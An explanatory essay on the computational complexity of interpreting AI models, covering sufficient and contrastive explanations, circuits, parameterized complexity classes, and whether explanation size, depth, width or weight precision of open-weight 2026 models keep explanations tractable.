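# Which structural parameters could frontier AI models keep small enough for tractable explanation?

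## What would make an explanation of a model tractable?

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine-learning model gives the outputs it does. Anyone who has a neural network's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) can recompute every intermediate value for any input. The difficulty is getting from billions of these values to an explanation short enough to use, and being sure that it is true of the model.

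Part of this difficulty is computing time. A line of theoretical work treats explaining a model's output on a given input as a computational problem, and studies how fast the time needed to find a specified kind of explanation grows with the size of the model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used this approach to compare kinds of models, defining one class as more interpretable than another if questions about its members are computationally easier to answer. They did not claim that this is the right notion of interpretability. It doesn't account for whether a person can understand an explanation, even a short and correct one, but an explanation has to be computed before it can be of any use.

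For neural networks, the exact versions of these problems are mostly intractable in the worst case, but many cases may still be easy. Parameterized complexity provides a systematic way to find them. It involves choosing a structural parameter, which is a number that describes the model, the input or the explanation and may stay small while everything else grows, and then determining whether the required computation explodes only as that number grows.

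There are many candidates for the parameters to keep small. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) lists the number of layers, the size of the widest layer, the total number of units, the numbers of input and output units, and the largest weight and bias. It counts each of these both for the whole network and for the circuit being sought. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies groups of models that vote on an answer, varying the number, size and type of the models. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) combines its model types with kinds of explanation and sets of parameters, which gives 2,304 combinations. Whether a model is explainable therefore depends a good deal on what one asks of it and which parameters one may assume to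 be small.

### Explanations on a small example

Suppose a bank uses a model that reads three yes-or-no variables about a loan applicant: a (owns a house), b (has a steady job) and c (has a guarantor). Each variable is called an input feature. The model approves the loan (output 1) if a is true, or if b and c are both true, and otherwise refuses it (output 0). Why does the model approve an applicant for whom all three are true, the input (1, 1, 1)?

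One answer is that she owns a house. If a = 1, the model approves the loan whatever b and c are. A set of input features whose values guarantee the output is a sufficient reason, which Ordyniak and colleagues and many others call an abductive explanation. The set {b, c} is also a sufficient reason, since a steady job and a guarantor secure the loan with or without a house. The full set {a, b, c} is trivially a sufficient reason too, because the complete input always determines the output.

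The full set would still guarantee approval without some of its features. Both {a} and {b, c} are subset-minimal, meaning that removing any feature from either leaves a set that no longer guarantees approval. Only {a} is also smallest, meaning that no sufficient reason has fewer features.

The distinction matters because a simple procedure finds a subset-minimal reason, but not necessarily the smallest one. It starts with all the features, goes through them one by one, and drops each feature whose removal leaves a set that still suffices. Trying to drop a first leads to {b, c}, while trying b first leads to {a}. The procedure needs only one check per feature (though each check may itself take a lot of computation), but the result depends on the order, and the procedure doesn't show whether a shorter reason exists. Finding the smallest reason requires comparing sets across the whole space.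 Explanation size is the number of features an explanation names, and most of the interest in short explanations concerns the smallest ones.

A contrastive explanation instead identifies what would have to change for the applicant to be refused. It is a set of input features whose change can alter the output. No single feature is enough here, but {a, b} is, because the model refuses her without the house and the job. {a, c} is also enough. Every contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every sufficient reason. If they shared none, one could change the contrastive features while holding the sufficient reason fixed, and the output would have to both change and stay the same.

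The explanations so far are local, meaning that each concerns one applicant. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour over all inputs. Ordyniak and colleagues define a global abductive explanation of approval as a partial description that forces approval for everyone who fits it, such as "owns a house". They define a global contrastive explanation of approval as a partial description that rules approval out, such as "no house and no steady job". Any local sufficient reason, written out with its values, is also a global abductive explanation. The global problem is to find such an explanation, or the shortest one, without starting from an applicant.

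So far the model might be a sealed box with three switches. Circuits are explanations of what goes on inside. Suppose that the bank's model is a network with three hidden units, which compute

- h₁ = max(0, b + c − 1),
- h₂ = max(0, a),
- h₃ = max(0, a + b + c − 2),

and that the network outputs 1 exactly when h₁ + h₂ + h₃ is at least 1. One can check the eight possible inputs and find that this network follows the bank's rule. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that reproduces a given behaviour, here with the remaining hidden units set to zero. (Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice, as Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge, and other methods put in a unit's average value or its value on some other input.)

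On the input (1, 1, 1), all three hidden units equal 1, so any one of them, together with the output unit, is a local circuit for the approval. Reproducing the network on all eight inputs requires h₁ and h₂ but not h₃. Yet a search for a smallest local circuit on (1, 1, 1) could return h₃, which is active only for applicants with all three advantages. The resulting circuit would match the network on that input but reject every other applicant the network approves. Adolfi and colleagues connect their analysis to "interpretability illusions" of this type, in which a simplified piece matches a model locally but not elsewhere. A claim about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, must therefore specify the inputs on which it was established.

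### How hard is too hard?

A model with n yes-or-no features has 2ⁿ possible inputs. One can try all of them when n is 3, but at n = 300 there are about 10⁹⁰. Complexity theory sorts problems by whether some method does essentially better than trying every possibility, and four of its classes come up often in work on explanation.

P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input size. Running a network once on one input is an example. NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. "Is there a contrastive explanation with at most k features?" is in NP, because one can check a yes answer by making the proposed change and running the model. coNP contains the problems for which every no answer has such a proof. "Is this set a sufficient reason?" is in coNP,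 because a single input that agrees with the original on the set but gets a different output proves that the answer is no. The class Σ₂ᵖ, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains problems of the form "Is there an x such that a condition checkable in polynomial time holds for every y?" "Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features?" has this form, where x is the set of features, y is a way of filling in the other features, and the condition is that the output stays the same.

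A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Barceló and colleagues proved that each of the three questions just quoted is complete for its class when asked about multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks of stacked layers. Decades of searching have produced no fast algorithms for such problems, and theorists work on the assumption that none exist, though nobody has proved it.

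The parameterized theory refines this by treating the parameter k separately from the input size n. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) · nᶜ, where c is a constant and f is any computable function. It is in XP if some algorithm solves it in time n to the power f(k). Both running times are polynomial in n once k is fixed, but in XP the exponent grows with k. With n = 1,000, k = 10 and a computer that carries out a billion steps a second, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ · n steps finishes in about a millisecond, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10³⁰ of them, or roughly thirty trillion years. If n grows to a million, the 2ᵏ · n algorithm takes about one second and the nᵏ algorithm takes 10⁶⁰ steps.

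Brute force often gives an XP algorithm. One can look for a contrastive explanation that uses at most k of a model's n yes-or-no features by flipping every set of at most k features and running the model each time. This takes on the order of nᵏ runs, which may be acceptable for k = 2. For W[1]-hard problems, researchers believe that no algorithm can keep the exponent from growing with k. W[1]-hardness plays the role here that NP-hardness plays in classical complexity theory. A W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable only if a whole family of problems is, including finding k people in a crowd who all know one another, and nobody has found a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm for that one.

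Some problems are worse still. They are hard at a constant value, meaning that they stay NP-hard (or hard for some other intractable class) even when the parameter is fixed at a small number. The textbook example is deciding whether the nodes of a network can be coloured with k colours so that no two linked nodes match. This is NP-hard for k = 3, so a guarantee that k is small does not make the problem tractable. Unless P = NP, such problems have no XP algorithm, and therefore no FPT algorithm.

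### The models that need explaining

Most of the theorems concern simple networks or decision trees with yes-or-no inputs. People care most about explaining large language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A few dimensions of these models correspond at least loosely to the parameters in the theorems.

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has about 160,000 entries. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers (7,168 in K3), and developers usually report the length of this list as the model's width. The list passes through a stack of layers (93 in K3), and the number of layers is the model's depth. Each layer has an attention part, which lets the computation at one position draw on the lists at earlier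 positions, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each position's list separately.

In most large open models of 2026, the feed-forward part is a mixture of experts, which replaces one big network with many small ones, the experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), K3's router computes a score for each of 896 experts, adds a correction specific to each expert, and selects the 16 with the highest totals. A separate operation compresses the token's list from 7,168 numbers to 3,584. Each selected expert transforms the compressed list, and the layer combines the results in proportion to the scores. Two more experts process the uncompressed list for every token.

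Researchers who look inside such a model usually study learned features rather than single units. A learned feature is a direction in the space of activations that represents a recognisable property, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. The active feature count, often written as L0 in papers, is the number of learned features that are non-zero on one token. Learned features have little in common with input features besides the name, and an explanation in terms of one does not readily translate into terms of the other.

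For the leading closed models, most of these numbers are not public. According to boringbot's newsletter article *DeepSeek V4 architecture deep dive*, Anthropic and OpenAI have no equivalent of the architecture report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its V4 models. This is a newsletter's judgement and not an audit, but a single published report would refute it. The dimensions below therefore come from open-weight models, as reported by their developers in Kimi K3's model card and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers a larger model, V4-Pro, and a smaller one, V4-Flash.

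| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 93 | 61 | 43 |
| Width | 7,168 | 7,168 | 4,096 |
| Parameters in total | 2.8 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Parameters active per token | 104 billion | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Experts per layer | 896, plus 2 shared | 384, plus 1 shared | 256, plus 1 shared |
| Experts used per token and layer | 16, plus 2 shared | 6, plus 1 shared | 6, plus 1 shared |
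| Weight precision | 4-bit | 4-bit for the routed experts | 4-bit for the routed experts |
| Context length (tokens) | 1,048,576 | 1 million | 1 million |

Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from November 2026, is in the same range, with 1.05 trillion parameters, 52 billion of them active, according to Mistral (2026).

The stand-ins perform fairly close to the closed models of their time. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 scores 93.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 92.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 94.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the harder HLE-Full, without tools, K3 scores only 43.5%, compared with 53.3% for Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* that V4-Pro trails the best closed models by three to six months. However, similar scores do not imply similar dimensions, because benchmarks would not reveal whether a closed model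 was much deeper or used many more experts at a time. The table is therefore good evidence of the dimensions a strong model can have, but weaker evidence of those the strongest models have.

Even the published numbers need care when used in a theorem. Width is the clearest example, because it can refer to three different quantities in the same model. In a theorem about multilayer perceptrons, width is the number of units in a layer, whereas the 7,168 in the table for K3 is the length of the list passed between layers. Each expert in K3's feed-forward part has a hidden layer of 3,072 units, so the 896 routed experts together have about 2.75 million units in a single layer. Counting only the experts used for one token, including shared ones, gives about 55,000.

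The size of the input also depends on what counts as a feature. If each token position is a feature, a full context has about a million features, each with 160,000 possible values, whereas the theorems mostly assume two. Bassan and colleagues note that their findings extend to discrete and real-valued inputs, so the restriction to two values is less serious than it looks.

### Four tests for a structural parameter

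Many numbers in a large model are small, but most of them are useless for explaining it. A structural parameter must pass four tests before it can support a claim that some explanation of a frontier model is tractable.

**Does bounding the parameter make the problem tractable?** The answer can depend heavily on the rest of the set-up. Bassan and colleagues found that a vote among a small number of decision trees is efficient to explain, while a vote among linear models is already intractable with two voters, although people usually regard both trees and linear models as easy to interpret. The parameter, the number of voters, is the same in both cases. A parameter may also help only in combination with others. For example, a problem may be fixed-parameter tractable for the sum of explanation size and width, but for neither alone. Such a result is useful, but it requires both numbers to be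 small at once. Any claim of tractability should therefore name the kind of explanation, the kind of model and everything else that has to be bounded.

**Is it small today?** Whether a value of k is small depends on the function f. Suppose an algorithm explains a model with n parameters in 2ᵏ · n steps, and a supercomputer performs 10¹⁸ steps a second. If k is the 16 experts that K3 uses per token in a layer, the computation takes a fraction of a second. If k is the 61 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it takes more than 100,000 years. The theory also allows f to grow much faster than 2ᵏ. A few dozen is therefore near the limit of what could count as small, and for many algorithms the limit is far lower. Numbers in the thousands, like any of the widths above, are far too large for an exponential f, although an algorithm whose running time depends polynomially on width could handle them.

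**Does it stay small when models grow?** A structural parameter that is small now but grows with the model's total size only postpones the difficulty. Published dimensions suggest that some structural parameters may stay constant. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion parameters, a quarter of K3's total, and a width of 7,168, the same as K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Three models from one year are weak evidence of a trend, and K3 has more layers than A.X K2 and three and a half times as many experts. Keeping one number constant by increasing others helps only if those increases don't make the model harder to explain.

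**Is the explained model the one people use?** Researchers can often make a parameter small by studying something other than the model people use. They can train a weight-sparse transformer, in which almost all weights are fixed at zero, and find small circuits in it, or they can replace a model's layers with an approximation built from learned features and explain the approximation. Low weight precision in K3 passes this test because Moonshot trains the model with 4-bit weights from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward and releases it in that form.

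Deployed models also change. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, reports that Moonshot followed K3 with K3.1 Pro just over three months later. The new model kept the 93 layers, but in 24 of them Moonshot replaced attention over the whole preceding text with a form that selects at most 2,048 token positions. This is arguably a step towards a smaller structural parameter, but a circuit found in K3 would need checking again in K3.1 Pro. Findings from the sparse model and the approximation likewise apply to the deployed model only as far as someone has measured how closely each matches it, and on which inputs.

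## Are short explanations easy to find?

Explanation size is the obvious first candidate for a structural parameter. People want short explanations anyway, and whoever runs the search can set the limit k at three or five features however large the model is, although an explanation within that limit may not exist. The more serious problem is that a small k doesn't always make the search tractable. Finding sufficient reasons in neural networks remains intractable even when k is zero. A small k does make contrastive explanations tractable to find, but the computation required depends heavily on how many values each feature can take.

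### Explanations of size zero

A sufficient reason with no features would guarantee the output while leaving every feature free, which is possible only if the model gives the same output on every input. So any method for finding smallest sufficient reasons, even one that worked only for k = 0, could also determine whether a model is constant.

Ordyniak and colleagues base many of their hardness proofs on the homogeneous-model problem, the problem of deciding whether a given model has any input whose output differs from that of the all-zero input. If no such input exists, the empty set is a sufficient reason for every input, and there are no contrastive explanations. If one does exist, the empty set is not a sufficient reason for any input.

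The question is already hard for decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules with a default answer. The bank's model can take this form: "if the applicant owns a house, approve", "if she has a job and a guarantor, approve", "otherwise refuse". A logical formula can join many conditions by "or", where each condition requires particular values of at most three yes-or-no variables. Deciding whether such a formula is true for all values of its variables is coNP-hard. If each condition becomes a rule with output 1 and the default is 0, the resulting decision set outputs 1 on every input exactly when the formula is always true.

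A neural network can represent the same formula, with one hidden unit for each condition. The bank's network already contains such a unit, since h₁ = max(0, b + c − 1) equals 1 when b and c are both true and 0 otherwise. A condition that requires b to be false uses 1 − b in place of b. If the network outputs 1 when at least one hidden unit equals 1, and 0 otherwise, its output is constant exactly when the formula is always true or always false. Running the network on any one input distinguishes these two cases. Checking whether a set of inputs is a sufficient reason is therefore coNP-hard for networks even when the set is empty, so fixing explanation size at zero does not remove the hardness.

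The size of an explanation is the number of features it fixes, but the work of checking it depends on the features it leaves free. If a model has 1,000 yes-or-no features and an explanation fixes three of them, there are 2⁹⁹⁷ ways to fill in the rest, or about 10³⁰⁰. A shorter explanation is a stronger claim because it has to hold for more inputs.

### When checking is easy

Explanation size is a more useful parameter for models in which checking is quick. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, one removes every branch that contradicts the fixed values and sees whether the remaining leaves all give the same output. This takes polynomial time, and so does finding a subset-minimal reason by dropping features one by one. To find the smallest reason, one can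 check every set of at most k features. This takes on the order of nᵏ checks, which puts the problem in XP.

The growing exponent is probably unavoidable. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason for a single decision tree is W[2]-hard when k is the parameter. W[2] contains W[1], so the problem is also W[1]-hard.

Their proof starts from the problem of deciding, given a list of committees, whether some group of k people includes at least one member of every committee. They give each person a yes-or-no feature and build a tree that outputs 1 exactly when the people whose features are 1 are the full membership of some committee. When every feature is 0, the tree outputs 0. A sufficient reason for this output must fix at least one member of every committee at 0. Otherwise, one could take a committee with no fixed members, set all its members to 1 and leave everyone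 else at 0, and the output would change. The smallest sufficient reason is therefore the smallest group that includes a member of every committee. All the difficulty here lies in choosing the group, since checking a proposed one is easy.

Decision sets have this difficulty, and their explanations are also hard to check. Ordyniak and colleagues show that finding their smallest sufficient reasons is hard even when the explanation size is constant and no rule has more than three conditions. The same holds for decision lists, whose rules apply in a fixed order. This is somewhat surprising, because people tend to think of if-then rules as at least as transparent as trees. Trees are easier because their leaves divide the inputs into groups that don't overlap, so one can inspect each group separately. Rules can overlap in any way, so one can't tell from the individual rules whether a few hundred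 of them together cover every input.

### Contrastive explanations

Contrastive explanations avoid the checking problem, because running the model once on the changed input is enough to confirm one. The brute-force search that flips every set of at most k features therefore works for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that the search needs only one run per set. Suppose A is a smallest contrastive explanation for an input. By definition, some other input gets a different output and differs from the original only on features in A. That input must differ on every feature in A, since otherwise the features that did change would form a smaller contrastive explanation. With yes-or-no features, the only way to change all of A is to flip each feature. So if the search tries smaller sets first, the first set whose flip changes the output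 is a smallest contrastive explanation.

This puts the problem in XP, but the search is practical only for small k. The proof covers only yes-or-no features, but a similar search works for text if it tries every possible replacement at each chosen position. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, about the size of Kimi K3's, this multiplies the number of runs by almost 160,000 for each position changed. For an input with 1,000 features or 1,000 tokens, trying every change of exactly the given size takes the following numbers of runs.

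| Features changed | Runs with yes-or-no features | Runs with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 499,500 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 6.8 × 10²³ |
| 5 | about 8.25 trillion | 8.7 × 10³⁸ |

At a thousand runs a second, trying all changes of three yes-or-no features takes 46 hours, and trying all changes of five takes about 260 years. The runs are independent, so more machines would shorten this in proportion. For tokens, replacing a single one in every possible way takes about as long as changing three yes-or-no features, and replacing two is already out of reach. One could allow only one replacement per position, such as a blank, which brings the counts back to those for yes-or-no features. But then an unsuccessful search rules out only changes of that kind, and some other word in the same place might still change the output. (Treating whole sentences as single features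 would also cut the number of runs.)

If a search shows that changing up to three of 1,000 features never alters the output, then any 997 of the features are a sufficient reason, but an explanation of that size is enormous. A set of features is sufficient exactly when it overlaps with every contrastive explanation, including those with hundreds of features, so finding the small contrastive explanations isn't enough to identify the small sufficient sets.

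For decision trees, a cleverer algorithm can avoid trying all the sets and find a smallest contrastive explanation in polynomial time. For decision sets the problem is W[2]-hard, again because it can encode the committee problem. Each committee gets a rule that outputs 1 when all its members' features are 1, and the starting input has every feature set to 1. Changing the output to 0 then requires switching off at least one member of every committee. A network with one hidden unit per committee behaves the same way, so a small k alone is unlikely to make the problem fixed-parameter tractable for networks either.

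Decision sets and lists do become fixed-parameter tractable if the rules are also short. Ordyniak and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time is proportional to aᵏ times the square of the model's size, where a is the number of conditions in the longest rule. The algorithm chooses a rule with the opposite output and makes the changes needed to satisfy it. If an earlier rule still applies, the algorithm has to break one of that rule's conditions, of which there are at most a. It can make at most k changes in total. For the bank's applicant, only the default rule gives a refusal. To reach it, the algorithm must break the house rule, which it can do in only one way, and then the rule about the job and the guarantor, where it can change either. This gives the feature sets {a, b} and {a, c}. With a = 3 and k = 5, there are at most 243 branches for each target rule, however many features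 the model uses. The method works because each rule mentions few features. In an ordinary dense network, every unit in the first hidden layer takes every input, so there is no short list of features to branch on.

### Explaining a sample instead of the model

Sufficient reasons can be easier to check against fewer inputs. *The Parameterized Complexity of Finding Concise Local Explanations* (Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider, 2023) analysed explanations drawn from a list of inputs that a black-box model has already classified. A set of features is an anchor for one of these inputs if every listed input with the same values for those features also has the same output. If a bank refused an applicant, her income and age form an anchor when the list contains no approved applicant with the same income and age.

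Checking an anchor against the sampled list takes polynomial time. Finding the smallest anchor is still W[2]-hard when explanation size is the parameter, because the committee puzzle can be encoded here too, with one listed input for each committee. Trying all sets of each size shows that the problem is in XP. Sampling therefore doesn't make the smallest anchor easy to find, and small explanation size has to be combined with another restriction to make the search fixed-parameter tractable.

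The simplest parameter to add is d, the largest number of features on which the input being explained differs from any listed input with a different output. Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider call this the maximum difference. For each such listed input, the anchor must include a feature on which it differs from the original, and there are at most d of these to choose from. Branching on this choice k times gives at most dᵏ candidates. With d = 10 and k = 3, that is 1,000 candidates, compared with 166 million sets of three features out of 1,000. Bounding d alone is not enough, because the problem remains NP-hard at d = 2.

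The other additions concern the graph that links each listed input to the features on which it differs from the original. If this graph has low rank-width, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable even when explanations are large. Low rank-width means roughly that one can keep splitting the graph so that the links across each split follow only a few patterns. Low twin-width, a less restrictive condition, is enough only if explanations are also small and one already has a decomposition of the graph that shows its twin-width to be low. These classifications stay the same if users also require the anchor to apply to many listed inputs with the same output.

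Ordyniak, Paesani and Szeider cite earlier work reporting that the maximum difference tends to be small in real datasets. For prompts to a language model it would usually be large, since two unrelated texts of 1,000 tokens differ at almost every position. The difference is small if one makes the list by editing a few tokens of the original prompt, but then only near copies of that prompt support the anchor.

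An anchor can be false of the model. Suppose the bank's list contains the applicant with all three advantages, an approved applicant with only a house, and a refused applicant with only a guarantor. "Has a steady job" is an anchor for the first applicant's approval, because the only refused applicant has no job. But the model refuses applicants who have only a job, and none of them are on the list.

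### How many tokens are enough?

Strict sufficiency is probably too strong a requirement for explanations of a language model. If an explanation fixes 20 tokens of a 1,000-token prompt, there are about 10⁵¹⁰⁰ ways to fill the other positions. Most of these are gibberish, but some contain an instruction to answer differently. Short, strictly sufficient reasons may therefore be rare in these models, as well as hard to find, and researchers measure weaker properties instead.

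One option is to keep the proof but require it to cover fewer inputs. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) defines a set of features as sufficient if holding their values fixed keeps the output the same for all inputs within a given distance of the original. Verifiers, which are programs that prove statements about a network's output over a region of inputs, can then check each removal until the set is subset-minimal, meaning that no more features can be removed. Neural additive models sum the outputs of separate small networks, one for each feature, and are very different from transformers. It is also unclear how to define distance for text, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

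*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) compares verified explanations with those from Anchors and SIS, two widely used methods that search for sufficient features without proving that they are sufficient. The two methods were faster, but at most 25% of their explanations were sufficient. The comparison requires networks that a verifier can handle, so the rate for language models could be quite different. Still, the result is a good reason to be cautious about claims of sufficiency that come without a proof.

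Measurements on text rely on running the model. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) describes a training method that rewards a model for giving a small sufficient subset of the input along with its prediction. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, it tests sufficiency in two ways, replacing all tokens outside the subset with either a mask token or random samples. In one negative review, "don't" and "off" were enough under masking. Under random sampling, the subset had to include longer phrases such as "wandering off the TV", since random words can push the prediction towards positive. The measured size of an explanation thus depends on what replaces the missing text, and a token count means little without that information.

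*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) measures how much recent text a language model needs to predict the next token. For passages where the model's top prediction is correct and confident, it looks for the shortest run of final tokens that still produces the same prediction with at least a set margin of confidence. This search takes little compute, because a passage of 1,000 tokens has only 1,000 such runs. But it only tests the effect of removing the earlier text, not of replacing it with different text. The words "the capital of France is" may be enough to predict "Paris" on their own, but not after an instruction to give wrong answers.

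Computing the exact share of fillings that preserve a network's output is #P-complete, as Bassan and colleagues note, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Estimating the share by random sampling is easier. If 3,000 random fillings all leave the output unchanged, one can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of fillings from the same distribution would change it. This bound holds for any model and any number of tokens, but only for fillings drawn at random from that distribution, not for text written to change the output.

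## Do few layers, narrow layers or low precision help?

Developers fix a model's depth, width and numerical precision before training, whereas whoever asks for an explanation can choose its size. If keeping depth, width or precision small made explanations tractable, developers could design models to be explainable. Few layers and low precision help very little. Narrow layers do help, but the known results require low precision as well as layers far narrower than those of current language models.

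### Shallow networks

Most of the hardness of explaining deep networks is already present with one hidden layer. Checking sufficiency is coNP-hard for the formula-encoding network from the previous section, which has only one. Barceló and colleagues note that all their hardness results for multilayer perceptrons hold for a small, fixed number of layers. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding small sufficient reasons is NP-hard with one hidden layer. Under standard assumptions, they also rule out fast algorithms that fail on only a few inputs, fast algorithms that are right with high probability, and algorithms that are always right and usually fast.

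Removing the last hidden layer does make the problem tractable. The network is then a perceptron, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold. Suppose a perceptron approves a loan. Each of the applicant's features contributes a known amount to the total, so we can rank the features by how much the approval depends on them. To check whether some set of k features is enough to guarantee approval, we fix the top k, set the others to their least favourable values and run the model once. The problem therefore becomes hard as soon as a network has one hidden layer, so limiting a network to a few hidden layers does not help.

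For contrastive explanations, Barceló and colleagues did find a sense in which more layers make the problem harder. They ask whether changing at most k features can alter the output, with k as the parameter. They measure the difficulty using a hierarchy of problems about circuits made of majority gates, each of which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Roughly, a problem is on level t if it is no harder than deciding whether switching on some k inputs makes a circuit with t layers of these gates output 1. The result depends on the unproven assumption that each level contains harder problems than the level below.

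For networks with 3t + 3 layers, the question is at least as hard as every problem on level t, and it belongs to level 3t + 7. So the question for 6-layer networks (t = 1) is on level 10, while the question for 36-layer networks (t = 11) is at least as hard as every problem on level 11. If level 11 is harder than level 10, then 36-layer networks are harder to explain than 6-layer ones. The same reasoning applies to networks with 3t + 3 and 9t + 27 layers for every t.

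The theorem separates two degrees of intractability. The brute-force search and the committee problem from the previous section apply at either depth, so cutting a network from 36 layers to 6 is unlikely to make the question fixed-parameter tractable. The two depths are also far apart. For a network of 42 layers, the theorem only guarantees that networks of 144 layers are harder, so even if it applied to transformers, it would not distinguish DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 43 layers, from Kimi K3, with 93.

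### Low precision

Checking sufficiency is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and three possible weight values, whereas each of Kimi K3's 4-bit weights can take 16. The network that encodes a formula needs only the weights 1, −1 and 0. For the condition "b and c are true and d is false", the hidden unit computes max(0, b + c − d − 1), with weight 0 for the variables that the condition leaves out. The constant terms of such units lie between −2 and 1.

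Adolfi and colleagues similarly show that finding small sufficient reasons is W[1]-hard even when the number of layers, the number of outputs, the largest weight, the largest bias and the explanation size are all small. That list doesn't include model width or the number of input features. The number of input features could not be included, because one can try every input when there are few features.

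Precision does matter when the model computes just one sum. Barceló and colleagues consider the problem of counting how many ways of filling in the free features lead to output 1. For a perceptron, this is #P-complete if the weights can have many digits, but easy if they are small integers. Suppose a perceptron has 1,000 yes-or-no features and integer weights from −8 to 7. The total always lies between −8,000 and 7,000, so it can take at most 15,001 values. One can go through the features one at a time and keep a table of how many fillings lead to each possible total so far. This takes about 15 million table entries, whereas trying every filling could mean trying 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. If the weights had hundreds of digits, every filling could produce a different total, and the table would be as long as the list of fillings.

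*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) found the same pattern in additive models, which apply a separate function to each feature and add the results. When each feature has a small fixed set of possible values, counting fillings is #P-complete in general but tractable if the coefficients in the sum are small integers. If the components are neural networks and features can take values from a large range, small coefficients no longer make counting tractable, because it is hard even to determine what a single component can contribute.

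Small integer weights don't make counting tractable for multilayer perceptrons. A hidden layer computes many sums from the same features, and feature values that raise one sum may lower another. Counting therefore needs one table that records all the sums jointly, rather than a separate table for each, and the size of that table depends on the number of units.

### Narrow networks

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) turns this idea into a theorem about width. It studies SHAP values, a popular way of dividing the credit for an output among the input features. For a set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their actual values and the others are random. The SHAP value of feature i is the average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over all orders of revealing the features, where S is the set revealed before i.

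Suppose the bank's eight possible applicants are equally likely. The model approves five of them, so v of the empty set is 5/8. Revealing first that the applicant owns a house raises the average to 1. Revealing her job first raises it only to 3/4, and revealing the house next adds another 1/4. Averaging each feature's contribution over the six possible orders gives 5/24 for the house and 2/24 each for the job and the guarantor. These add up to 3/8, the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its average output. With three features this can be done by hand, but with n features the definition involves 2ⁿ sets, and each v(S) is an average over exponentially many fillings.

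The networks in the theorem are binarized, meaning that all weights and all outputs of units are −1 or +1. Each unit counts how many of its inputs match the signs of their weights, and outputs +1 if the count reaches a threshold R. Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing SHAP values for these networks is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. With width as the parameter, the problem is in XP. With width and R together as the parameter, it is fixed-parameter tractable, however many layers and inputs the network has.

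A simplified version of the algorithm has two stages. Everything after the first hidden layer depends only on the outputs of that layer's W units, so the first stage runs the rest of the network once for each of the 2ᵂ possible output patterns and stores the results in a table. The second stage reads the input features one at a time and keeps a running count for each of the W units, stopping each count when it reaches R. There are at most (R + 1)ᵂ combinations of counts, and the final combination determines the pattern and hence the network's output. To compute v(S), the algorithm tracks the probability of each combination rather than of each input. SHAP weights a set by its size alone, so the algorithm can cover all sets at once by also tracking how many features it has revealed.

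Width in this theorem does not include the input layer, so the theorem covers networks that read thousands of features through a narrow first layer. The number of inputs contributes only a polynomial factor to the running time, because the algorithm reads the features one after another. If inputs counted towards width, the result would be trivial. A network with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible input combinations, so one can explain it by trying them all, whatever its internal structure.

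The table below shows how fast the two stages grow. The last two columns give the number of combinations of counts for thresholds of 2 and 500. A threshold of 500 would be typical of a unit that compares about half of 1,000 inputs.

| Width | Output patterns | Combinations of counts, R = 2 | Combinations of counts, R = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 1.3 × 10⁸ |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | about 10⁵⁴ |
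| 5,000 | about 10¹⁵⁰⁵ | about 10²³⁸⁶ | about 10¹³⁴⁹⁹ |

A binary layer of width 20 has only about a million states, so the first stage is feasible, but the second is not unless the thresholds are very low. Earlier work that Marzouk and colleagues cite shows that developers can lower thresholds during training, although its aim was to make networks easier to verify. A layer of width 5,000 has 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ states, so even the first stage is infeasible. A single expert in Kimi K3 has thousands of hidden units, and their outputs are not binary.

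The theorem also depends on low precision. With weights of unlimited precision, computing SHAP values is intractable even for a network with a single sigmoid unit, which passes one weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. The method needs both low precision, which turns each unit's sum into a small count, and low width, which limits the number of possible combinations of counts across units.

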